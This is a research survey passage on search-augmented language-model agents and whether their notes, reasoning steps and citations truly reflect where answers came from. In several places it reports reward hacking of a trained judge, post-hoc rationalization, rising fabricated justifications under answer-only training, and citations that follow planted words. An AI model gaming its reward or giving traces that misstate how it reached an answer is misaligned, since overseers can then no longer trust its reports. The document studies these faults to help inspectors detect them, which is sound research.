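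Models trained to write notes may answer better partly because they read their own notes, but they also searched more often and sent better queries. On the multi-article sets, more than half of AutoRefine's searches returned the answer, compared with 30–40% for Search-R1 and ReSearch. Some of the gain may come from better documents, with the notes mainly helping the model decide what to search for next. Retraining without notes changes the whole system, so the comparison doesn't show whether a particular note led to a particular answer.

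The notes condense the documents well. They are 100–200 tokens long, compared with 600 or more for the documents, and by the end of training they contain the answer about as often as the search results do. But these rates are taken over many questions, so they would also match if the model dropped answers that the search had found about as often as it supplied answers that the search had missed.

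Notes are no longer needed for the best accuracy at this size. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) reached an average of 0.440 with a 3B model that writes none. It alternated GRPO with a second kind of training, in which a copy of the model sees the queries from a successful attempt and the model learns to imitate the copy's word predictions. The case for keeping notes therefore depends on how much they help someone inspecting the model.

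### What an inspector can conclude from the notes

AutoRefine's training does not require the model to find a fact, write it in a note and answer from that note. A trace can still read as if this happened, for example when it contains a note that Wundt's father was Maximilian Wundt and then gives the same name as the answer.

When the answer is right, the notes don't affect the reward. An attempt that answers "Maximilian Wundt" gets the full score even if its notes are irrelevant or false, and GRPO then makes those notes more likely. But if accurate notes lead to right answers more often, training will indirectly favour them on average. I expect this effect to be strongest on hard questions and weakest where the model can already answer from memory, which is also where an inspector most needs help telling whether an answer came from memory or evidence.

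The check on the notes also tests only for words. The first passage in the printed run gives the psychologist's full name, Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt. A note that copied this name would pass because it contains both words of the reference answer, even though it describes the wrong man. A name the model recalled from its weights would pass too, because the software never compares the notes with the documents. *SIGHT* (2026) uses almost the same rule, with 0.2 in place of 0.1.

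The documents stay in the model's context after it writes the notes, so it can take the answer from a passage, the notes or memory, and the trace looks the same in each case. To tell these sources apart, an experimenter could change the name in the notes, leave the passages unchanged and let the model continue.

An inspector can still use the notes as an index to the retrieved passages. Comparing 150 tokens of notes with those passages is manageable and will reveal claims that the documents don't support, but it won't show whether the notes or the passages changed the answer.

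### R-Search: evidence that another model can use

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, have the model write out its evidence once, after the last search and just before the answer. The prompt tells it to include all potentially relevant information from the results, in the original wording. Software then gives the question and this evidence, without the documents, to Llama-3.2-3B, a model from a different family whose weights stay fixed. The reward is

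F1(the model's own answer) + F1(Llama's answer) + up to 0.4 for format

Here, even a correct answer can lose up to one point out of 2.4 if its evidence is useless. The test is also harder to pass by accident than a search for words. For example, a note containing only the son's full name would probably not lead Llama to name the father.

But Llama may answer correctly from memory, whatever the evidence contains. Evidence that stated the answer without a source would also help it answer correctly. The prompt calls for the documents' original wording, but no term in the reward compares the evidence with the documents. The reward therefore measures whether the evidence is useful to another model. The documents also remain in the context when R-Search's model writes its own answer, so that answer may not depend on the evidence at all. Other researchers have since tested whether the citations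 of Search-R1 and R-Search follow the evidence.

Removing the evidence step and its reward lowered average F1 across seven question sets from 52.4% to 49.2% with a 3B model and from 58.6% to 57.2% with a 7B model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also gave the finished evidence to two other models, Llama and the much stronger GLM-4-Plus, and both improved on two sets of multi-article questions. That's decent evidence that the extracts hold useful information, at least for models that didn't do the searching.

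### Forcing the answer through extracts

A stricter approach withholds the documents from the answering step, so that they can affect the answer only through the extracts. *Attribute First, then Generate* by Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) was an early step in this direction. Their system first selects relevant spans from the source documents and groups them, with one group for each planned sentence. It then writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group. The selected spans become the citations.

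On questions that need long answers, an automatic check found that the cited text supported 78.7% of the system's sentences, compared with 49.8% for a method that adds citations as it writes. A variant that plans and writes in one pass reached 89.3%. The citations averaged 65 tokens per sentence instead of 2,153, and people needed less than half as much effort to check them. On summaries of several documents, the system scored lower than the other method, 79.5% compared with 88.7%, perhaps because the other method cited whole documents, and longer text is more likely to contain support for a sentence.

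However, the later steps receive the documents themselves, with the chosen spans highlighted and the text cut off after the last highlight. A generated sentence could therefore draw on a nearby unhighlighted line that its citation does not include.

*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap. Its system, EviOmni, reasons about the passages and writes a short extract, and the answering model then receives only the question and the extract. During training, the model answers each question three times, from the passages and reasoning, from the extract alone, and from everything together, and the reward is the average of the three F1 scores. For the extract-only answer, the software deletes the passages and reasoning from the input, and the model processes the remaining text from scratch.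 Blocking the model's attention to that text instead would not be enough, because the model's internal representation of the extract would already contain information from it.

The table gives exact match. Natural Questions is a set of real Google queries.

| Model and question set | No passages | Full passages | Extract only | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Natural Questions | 13.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% | 38× |
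| 1.5B, HotpotQA | 12.4% | 19.2% | 20.5% | 33× |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 25.0% | 48.8% | 47.0% | 18× |

Making the model answer from an extract instead of the full passages lowers the score by at most two points here, which seems a small loss. An inspector then knows that the passages could have affected the answer only through the extract's few dozen words.

The model's answer may still not come from the retrieved passages, for two reasons. First, the 7B model answers a quarter of Natural Questions correctly with no passages, so it may ignore a good extract and answer from memory. Second, the extract is free text, so the model can include something it remembered or inferred. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses the second problem with constrained decoding, which limits the model's choice of next token so that it copies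 evidence word for word from a retrieved document.

A model that copies evidence verbatim can still post-rationalize when it selects what to copy. If it already favors "Maximilian Wundt" as the answer, it may extract a sentence because the sentence contains that name. The answering step would then depend on the extract, but the extractor's prior answer would have determined what the extract contained.

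### Rewarding the documents a search finds

In 2026 several teams moved the reward from the model's notes to the documents. *SEEDS* (2026) computes its evidence reward only from text that the search software inserted, so that text written by the model can't pass as something it retrieved. *EG-GRPO* (2026) starts from a list of facts needed for each question and rewards each search for the listed facts that no earlier search found. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards the share of required facts that the model identifies, backs with cited pages and connects to its conclusion.

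Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, do without lists of facts. They ask how likely a frozen copy of the model is to produce the reference answer from the documents found so far:

Φ(D) = average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, given the question and documents D

A useful search raises Φ, which is close to REALM's retrieval utility but applied to a growing set of documents. Wang and colleagues exclude the model's reasoning and queries from the input because a model could otherwise raise its score by hinting at candidate answers in its own text. AutoRefine's check on the notes has this weakness.

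In the paper's illustration, Φ starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after a second search returns distracting text, and stays there after a third. The better of the paper's two methods credits each search with the change in Φ from just before that search to the end. Before scaling, the first search therefore gets a credit of 1 and the second gets −3. A search that returns only documents already seen can't earn positive credit. Training uses these figures to make a small adjustment to the credit for each search's reasoning and query, while the final answer receives only the ordinary exact-match reward.

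This raised average exact match over answer-only GRPO from 37.2% to 38.2% with a 3B model and from 37.8% to 42.6% with a 7B model. At 3B, it supplied a learning signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. Repeated queries appeared in 23.9% of the untrained 3B model's runs, 42.4% after answer-only training and 24.8% with the new credit. All the trained models used all three allowed searches on essentially every question, so the number of searches in their logs doesn't show how many they needed.

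Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Φ can undervalue a document that supplies only an intermediate fact. Φ is also limited as a guide for someone inspecting a trace, because it measures how much the documents would help a model that sees nothing else, and the model that wrote the trace may have answered some other way.

### Rewarding dependence on evidence

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, reward influence more directly. After each search, they compare how likely the model's next piece of reasoning and next query were with the new results visible and with the results masked:

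score = (log p(next step | results visible) − log p(next step | results masked)) / number of tokens

As with REALM's retrieval utility, a score near zero means the text made little difference. They trained a 3B model with this reward alone, with an answer-only reward alone, and with both together.

| Reward | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
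| Answer only | 18.6% | 12.4% | 0.336 |
| Influence only | 43.8% | 31.7% | 0.393 |
| Both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 0.456 |

Rewarding influence alone made the model respond to whatever the search returned, useful or not. Adding the answer reward made it more selective. Even so, when Guo and colleagues classified the finished runs with a language model's help, they counted only 70.2% of the correct ones as driven by retrieved evidence, compared with 59.4% for a rival method. The influence score also covers only the reasoning and queries, so the model isn't directly rewarded for basing its answer on the documents.

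The training reward in *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does cover the answer. A correct answer after a search earns a bonus if it would change without the retrieved documents and the model couldn't have answered from memory. A correct answer without a search earns a bonus if memory was enough. Testing these conditions on every attempt would be slow, so small predictors estimate them from the network's internal activity. The team fits the predictors to real tests on 300 questions and refits them every 25 updates. Refitting proved necessary. By update 150 with the 3B model, a never-refitted predictor of whether the answer depended on the documents scored 0.589, not far above chance (0.5), while the refitted one scored 0.878.

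They then took questions that the models had searched for and answered correctly, and replaced the fact in the documents that gave the answer. With 3B models on Natural Questions, Search-G1 kept its original answer in 3.4% of cases, and a version of Search-R1 did so in 4.9%. Answer-only training had therefore already produced answers that nearly always changed with the documents, at least in a small model that could answer just 14% of such questions from memory. This is encouraging for anyone reading those traces, but larger models know more and may rely less on the documents, and altered text can also change an answer by confusing the model.

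In a separate check, human judges found adequate support in the trace for 84.2% of the answers that Search-G1 got right after searching, leaving roughly one correct answer in six without it.

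## Checking whether each step of a trace follows from the last

A retrieval trace has step consistency if each part reads as following from the part before it. The query should fit the thought before it, the next thought should take account of what the search returned, and the answer should match the last thought. Someone who opens a trace will probably check this first. The checks require only the text, so software can run them on thousands of traces.

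Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned these checks into scores and used them in a training method called VERITAS. The scores reveal faults in the traces of existing agents, and VERITAS raised both consistency and accuracy. But a consistent trace is weak evidence of where an answer came from. It's also hard to tell how much the traces improved, because the judge that supplied the reward also scored the results.

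### Three links

| Link | What should hold | Main method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows from a gap in knowledge that the thought raised | Entailment model |
| Retrieved information to thought | The thought is a valid summary of the new results, or an inference from them | Judge model |
| Thought to answer | The last thought before the answer supports it | String match |

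An entailment model is a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Here it receives each thought and its query. A sensible query can fail this test because thoughts often only hint at what the search model needs next, so Xu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the pairs. The two methods agreed on about 95% of Search-R1's queries for Natural Questions.

The entailment model often rejected short answers that fit the last thought, so the last link is tested with string match instead, which checks whether the words of the answer appear in that thought. On HotpotQA, 77.4% of Search-R1's answers pass the string match, but only 46.1% pass the entailment test.

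The middle link, from retrieved information to reasoning, matters most for judging whether a model used its evidence, and it's also the hardest to score. The paper's definition requires a valid summary or deduction. The judge's prompt is looser and requires only that the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". Reasoning that mentions a passage but misstates it could pass if the prompt is taken literally.

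Xu and colleagues call all three measures "faithfulness". Wallat and colleagues used that word for citations to passages that affected the answer, and none of the three measures tests for a causal effect.

### How existing agents score

Xu and colleagues scored agents whose training had rewarded right answers and, in one case, correct formatting. The table shows results for the 7B models on HotpotQA. Claude judged the first two links, and the third was scored by string match.

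| Agent | Exact match | Thought to query | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

Exact match varies by only three points across these agents, while the consistency scores vary widely. Even Search-R1, one of the better agents, fails the information-to-thought check more than 40% of the time. The paper describes thought-to-query scores as high for every agent it evaluated, but DeSA scored only 0.256.

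In one of the printed failures, Search-R1 was asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned a passage stating that the banker Walter E. Sachs was born to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, which identifies the husband. The model wrote that there was "no information about Louisa Goldman's husband", proposed a different approach, sent exactly the same query, and answered "partner". The passage describes Walter, the son, as a partner at Goldman Sachs, so the answer may well have come from there, in which case the passage influenced the answer even though the model misreported it in its thought.

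In another run, the question was which genre Wim Schuhmacher is associated with. The conclusion of the last thought was "parapsychology", but the answer was "reality television".

### The variant with a format reward

The second agent in the table comes from Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They added a reward for correct formatting to Search-R1, because a badly formatted query doesn't trigger a search at all. For the 7B model the reward is

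- 1 for a right answer in the right format
- 0.6 for a right answer in the wrong format
- 0.4 for a wrong answer in the right format
- 0 otherwise

The software checks that every marker has a partner, that the parts come in the required order, and that no text falls outside them. It doesn't check what the parts contain. A thought must follow each set of search results, but an empty thought would pass.

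The format reward helped some models a lot. With PPO training, it raised the 3B base model's average exact match over seven question sets from 0.303 to 0.389. It hardly changed accuracy for the 7B version that Xu and colleagues examined. In their own runs, average exact match was 0.436 with the reward and 0.431 without it. But the traces were much worse without the reward. The average information-to-thought score fell from 0.608 to 0.363, and the average thought-to-answer score fell from 0.808 to 0.150.

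Xu and colleagues read the traces and found that the model often went straight from the search results to its next request. A typical thought consists of "I need to find out" followed by the information to search for, with no mention of the documents the model has just received. The model also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. In those cases, its last thought was a plan for another search and didn't contain the answer.

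The model could answer straight from the documents, so the score of 0.150 doesn't mean that 85% of the answers lacked evidence. The variant matched Search-R1's accuracy, which suggests that a model of this size doesn't need to write about its documents to answer these questions. This result doesn't show whether the original Search-R1 relies on its thoughts, because the two models were trained differently.

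The variant's traces are still much less useful to an inspector, because they list the documents but don't show which fact the model took from them. Neither the accuracy figures nor the format check would have revealed this problem.

### Rewarding consistent steps

VERITAS starts from Search-R1's training and adds two of the three links to the reward:

reward = 1.0 × exact match + 0.05 × information-to-thought + 0.02 × thought-to-answer

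Xu and colleagues left out thought-to-query because Search-R1 already did well on it. The weights on the other two scores are very small. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with a perfectly consistent trace gets a reward of 0.07, while a right answer with an incoherent trace gets 1. The added terms mainly affect how attempts rank against others that are equally right or equally wrong. Unlike AutoRefine's bonus for notes, they also count when the answer is right, so an attempt that answers correctly but ignores its documents gets a slightly lower reward. Raising either weight above 0.05 reduced accuracy.

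Asking Claude to judge every thought during training would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a smaller judge to imitate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples from Search-R1's traces, and a 14B Qwen model learned from 24,000 of them. On the other 3,000, it matched Claude's labels 89.9% of the time. Claude matched its own labels only 92.0% of the time when asked again, so the small judge could hardly have done much better.

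The consistency reward also starts after the first pass through the training data, during which only the answer counts toward the reward. The new reward weights then rise steadily to their full values over the next half pass and stay there.

The version that added only the information-to-thought reward had the highest average accuracy. The table compares it with Search-R1 and with a run that used the same reward from the start. 2Wiki and Bamboogle, like HotpotQA and MuSiQue, contain questions that need several facts.

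| Question set | Exact match: Search-R1 | Delayed | From the start | Information to thought: Search-R1 | Delayed | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.471 | 0.762 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| PopQA | 0.450 | 0.463 | 0.480 | 0.695 | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| HotpotQA | 0.437 | 0.445 | 0.437 | 0.614 | 0.718 | 0.786 |
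| 2Wiki | 0.381 | 0.423 | 0.429 | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.595 |
| MuSiQue | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.174 | 0.442 | 0.490 | 0.619 |
| Bamboogle | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.400 | 0.651 | 0.744 | 0.749 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.447 | 0.433 | 0.608 | 0.697 | 0.766 |

With the delayed start, accuracy rose on all seven sets. Three more runs with different random seeds averaged between 0.442 and 0.446, so the gain over Search-R1 is small but probably real. Average thought-to-answer consistency also rose, from 0.808 to 0.869, although this version didn't reward it. That score uses string matching, so it can't reflect a mistake by the trained judge.

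The results for the separate question sets don't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning leads to better answers. Natural Questions had the largest gain in information-to-thought (17 points) but the smallest gain in accuracy (0.4 points). On 2Wiki, consistency barely changed while accuracy rose by 4.2 points. Perhaps the extra reward improved training in a way this score doesn't capture, such as better queries. At these weights, rewarding consistency didn't reduce accuracy.

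### Was the early reward hacked?

Rewarding consistency from the start produced the most consistent traces, with an average of 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433. Xu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, which normally means that a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They cite the lower accuracy and signs that the model explored less. Its output became more predictable and stayed closer to the original model's.

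The drop in accuracy is less certain than it looks from the averages. Bamboogle accounts for about 58% of the gap between the two VERITAS runs, but it has only 125 questions, so its 5.6-point difference is seven answers. On PopQA, which has over 14,000 questions, the early-reward model was more accurate. When every question is weighted equally, using the dataset sizes listed in the paper, the gap shrinks from 1.4 points to about 0.1. The early-reward model was also no less accurate than Search-R1 on average.

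Even a clear drop in accuracy wouldn't establish hacking, because the model might have traded a little accuracy for traces that really were more consistent. Evidence of hacking would be thoughts that the judge passed but a careful reader would fail, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison for this run. Reduced exploration is a good explanation for a weaker model, but it can happen without hacking. A model that had found an odd way to pass the judge's checks might be expected to drift more from the original, not less.

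On 2Wiki, the early reward raised information-to-thought from 0.349 to 0.595, and the model trained with it was the most accurate of the three. Either the traces became much more consistent without any loss of accuracy, or the judge became much more lenient. Reading a few dozen traces would probably show which happened.

### The judge that scored its own training

Xu and colleagues used the small judge both to train VERITAS and to score the finished model. They defend this by saying that they used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to diagnose existing agents, and that one of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand. The small judge matched the human labels on 91 of these examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 87, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 85.

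The hand check shows that the judge is reasonably accurate on the kind of traces it learned from. With 100 examples, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%, so it isn't clearly better than Claude. The larger problem is that the examples came from the judge's own test set, which consisted of Search-R1's traces from before VERITAS training. A 9% error rate would matter little if the judge made the same errors before and after training, but reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, including thoughts that the judge passes by mistake. The judge might pass some thoughts just because they begin with a stock phrase such as "Based on the search results".

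Some evidence suggests the judge is less reliable on unfamiliar traces. On Natural Questions, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88% of Search-R1's thoughts but only 73% of those from the variant with the format reward. It also passed more of the variant's thoughts than Claude did (34% versus 24%). Having Claude or human readers score the VERITAS traces would have been a much better check than having Claude score Search-R1's.

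*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. Its method, CRAFT, gives a model a fixed set of documents and trains it to write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. A judge model checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, makes claims those documents support, and leads to the answer. Two annotators applied the same checks to 500 traces from the trained 7B model and agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average. The judge was slightly too lenient, but there was no sign of widespread gaming.

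However, the judge's reward had little effect. On MuSiQue, the share of traces rated consistent overall was 58.5% before training, 82.0% after training without the judge's reward, and 83.9% with it. Across all the 7B comparisons, the reward added between 1.5 and 2.3 points. Most of the improvement came from rewarding the right format, answer and list of documents. Rewarding the right list requires training data that identifies the documents each question needs, which an agent searching the open web usually won't have.

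According to *MedAgent-R1* (2026), training a medical agent on answers alone raised the share of fabricated justifications from 16.5% to 31.8%. Making the reward depend on whether the evidence supported the reasoning cut that share to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. The paper says this method can enforce grounding in the evidence, but can't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

### Consistent steps and actual causes

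The same restriction applies to VERITAS. A model that answers from memory can still summarize an agreeing passage accurately and pass the checks on all three links. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out more generally that a judge that sees only the generated text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from rationalization. It also warns that such judges may favour explanations that merely sound plausible. Answer-only training may have other faults, but it doesn't reward such explanations.

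*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) states the difficulty precisely, using small artificial tasks. A model's answer can depend on both the original problem and the reasoning it has written:

answer = f(problem, reasoning)

In step-by-step reasoning, the model's answer depends only on the written reasoning, while in skip-step reasoning it depends only on the problem. When the written reasoning is correct, both kinds of model give the same answer and their traces look identical. Their answers differ only if someone changes the reasoning without changing the problem.

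Consistency is still worth checking, because an inconsistent trace can't be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the text is consistent and inserting altered reasoning changes what the model then argues or answers. The influence reward that Guo and colleagues used for search agents also tests for an effect, but not on the final answer.

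In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often consistent steps fail such a test. They tested twelve models on tasks where the written intermediate steps fully determine the right output. In one task, the model fills in a true-or-false checklist for a chemistry answer and then adds up the marks. The researchers changed an entry and asked for the total again. They counted how often the original output matched the model's own steps, and how often the new output matched the edited steps as well.

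On a fact-checking task, the average fell from about 72% to 49%. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, had the largest drop, when predicting the output of a short program. Its answers matched its own written steps 74% of the time, but matched them both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. It could probably work out the output directly from the program. Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 70% to 64% on the chemistry task, which is much harder to answer without the checklist.

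None of these models was searching, so the percentages don't carry over to search agents. But a search agent can often bypass its written steps too, by answering from memory or straight from the documents. Somov and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when an external tool computed the final result from the written steps, which kept the model from bypassing them.

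## Moving a few words to see whether citations follow

Somov and colleagues tested written steps by changing one and running the model again. To test citations in a similar way, an experimenter can copy a few words of the model's answer into a passage that doesn't support that answer, run the model again, and check whether the citation moves to that passage. If it does, the matching words helped determine where the citation went.

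Two teams have run this planting test, and both found that some citations moved. Their results are good evidence that a model can cite the wrong passage while the right one is still available to it, but much weaker evidence about where the answers came from. The second team also compared three search agents with the model they were trained from, and found no sign that rewarding correct answers makes citations more faithful.

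### Four words about Heath Ledger

Khan and Bhuyan report a run of the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and supplied five passages. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article on Ledger and states that he played the part. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode, "Christmas with the Joker", and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.

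They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead of passage 1, which was still there, unchanged.

Khan and Bhuyan used fixed rules, with no judge model, to repeat this thousands of times. Software picks the four consecutive words in a sentence that have the most characters and adds them to the end of another passage. After the rerun, it finds the new sentence that best matches the old one by word overlap and checks whether that sentence cites the altered passage.

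### The first results, on Command R+

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues introduced the planting test in a December 2024 preprint and describe it more fully in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model works in four stages: it predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and writes one with them.

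Wallat and colleagues gave the model questions from Natural Questions, with five passages for each. They took a phrase, usually about four tokens long, to which the model had attached a citation and inserted it into one of three kinds of document.

| Where they planted the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Planted document cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all tests |
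|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| A document cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The paper calculates its shares only from tests where the phrase reappeared, because the others give no citation to compare. The last column also includes the tests where the phrase did not reappear, and counts them as tests where the citation did not follow.

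One of the random documents described Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. After "Carl Weathers" was added to the end of the document, the model cited it, along with the two passages it had cited before, for the statement that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents actually supported the statements. For the cases where the citation had moved to the planted document, they gave the model that document alone, and it produced the original phrase only 14–21% of the time. Given the documents it had originally cited, it produced the phrase about 30–40% of the time. The planted documents were therefore poorer sources, as intended, but 30–40% is surprisingly low for documents that had supposedly produced the statements. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model's output is unstable, or that some of the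 original citations were unfaithful too.

### What happens when nothing is planted

A raw rate doesn't show how often the model would have cited the same document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate must be 0. Removing the four planted words restores the original input exactly, and because the software always picks the most probable next token, the model repeats its original answer. The test uses only passages that this answer did not cite for the sentence in question. The raw rate therefore equals the effect of planting the words.

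The control, which is the citation rate without planted words, can be 100% if the model had already cited the passage for a different sentence. Suppose the first sentence of an answer cites passage 1 and the second cites passage 4. The experimenter plants words from the first sentence in passage 4 and counts a success if the new answer cites passage 4 anywhere, which the original answer already did. On Natural Questions, 69 of 69 answers cited the passage when no words were planted, and 58 (84%) cited it after planting. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 16 points, though the 84% would look very bad for the model if reported without the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations in the sentence that the words came from, the result was 9 of 69 (13%), with a control of 0.

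Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure probably doesn't have this fault, because they say they counted citations for the same statement, which the chosen document had not supported before.

An experiment that adds the words to a random passage needs a measured control, because it changes the passage too. In Khan and Bhuyan's 7,625 controls, the model under test cited the random passage 17 times (0.2%), so the control makes little difference here, although nobody could have known that in advance.

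Khan and Bhuyan treat the effect with uncited passages as their main measure. For the base model, it was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI (questions with several answers), 14.8% on HAGRID (also based on Wikipedia) and 2.9% on RAGTruth (web text). They can't say whether the low figure for RAGTruth comes from its passages or its longer answers. A rate from one question set shouldn't be taken as a model's general rate.

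### Why 14% and not 57%

Both teams used Natural Questions, and their rates with random documents were similar, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen. The rates differed much more with relevant documents, at 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen. A general difference in how faithfully the two models cite would not obviously produce that pattern.

The number of citations allowed is a more likely cause. Command R+ cites about three of its five documents per statement, so a planted document can be cited alongside the others, as the Nixon passage was. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt requires exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage has to replace the original. Adding a citation is presumably easier than replacing a good source, and it does less harm because a reader who checks all the citations will still find the right one.

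The choice of documents probably contributed too. Command R+ screens documents for relevance before it answers, and a passage about Nixon should often fail that screening. Wallat and colleagues got the 57% figure using documents that the model had already predicted to be relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage among the top five from a keyword search. Some of the gap also comes from which tests were counted, since including every test lowers 57% to 39%.

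The models also differ in size and training, so the published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Running Qwen with several citations allowed per sentence would be an easy first step.

### Three search agents and their base model

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search all have versions trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Khan and Bhuyan gave these agents and the base model the same passages and prompt, so that any differences would come from the additional training. The table shows how often the citation followed words planted in an uncited passage.

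| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan compare each agent with the base model by a difference-in-differences. They work out the effect of planting for each model, then subtract one effect from the other. For R-Search on RAGTruth:

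- R-Search: 52/879 − 0/879 = 5.9%
- Base model: 25/864 − 0/864 = 2.9%
- Difference: 5.9 − 2.9 = 3.0 percentage points

A positive difference means the agent's citations followed planted words more often than the base model's did. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points. To calculate it, Khan and Bhuyan resampled whole questions, because the sentences in one answer share the same passages and aren't independent. This is the only one of the twelve comparisons that remains significant after a correction for testing three agents.

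No agent improved detectably. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the base model by between −1.6 and +4.3 points, with no consistent direction.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, an improvement of that size would halve the base rate. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller but still useful improvement, such as a drop from 14% to 10%. The RAGTruth estimates are more precise because that dataset supplied more sentences. Its intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.7 points for either Search-R1 or ReSearch, although the base rate was so low that the largest possible improvement was 2.9 points.

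The lack of improvement is what one would expect, since none of the three agents' rewards depends on citations.

R-Search's reward covers the evidence it writes down as well as its answer, so it is a less clear example of answer-only training. It did worse than the base model on all four question sets, although rewarding evidence might have been expected to help. The evidence for a real decline is weak. No difference was significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in random passages, or when they counted citations anywhere in the answer. With that broader count, R-Search did slightly better than the base model on Natural Questions.

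### Can the comparison be trusted?

Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' search because agents that searched for themselves would find different passages, which could then explain a difference in citations. The result therefore applies only to agents reading five supplied passages. An agent might cite more faithfully when it has searched for a particular fact and found it.

The agents were also unused to the required format, which replaced their usual search loop with a single reply that had a bracketed citation after every sentence. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of Natural Questions and 52% of QAMPARI, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model. Perhaps Search-R1 would have searched again if the format had allowed it. The software also discarded any answer in which at least one sentence broke the citation rule.

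As a result, the models were compared on partly different questions. R-Search declined least often on every set, so it may have answered more questions with poor passages. If citations are easier to move on those questions, R-Search would look worse without having become worse at citing. Search-R1 could look better for the opposite reason. Comparing each agent with the base model only on questions that both answered would largely fix this problem.

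Khan and Bhuyan also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents also differ from the base model in having had further training and in having been trained on retrieval data. Adding a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning would separate these effects. The distinction doesn't matter much for deciding whether to trust Search-R1's citations. It matters more for explaining R-Search, and it's still possible that one part of the training helped while another did harm.

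### What a moved citation means

The most serious objection to the test is that a model citing the altered passage could just be following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt tells the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. In the Heath Ledger run, a passage about the Joker now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which could be read as a broken-off statement that he plays the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge the problem and have not checked by hand how often it arises. Citing a speech by Nixon as a source on *Rocky* is harder to defend, and in every case the passage that the model originally cited was still available.

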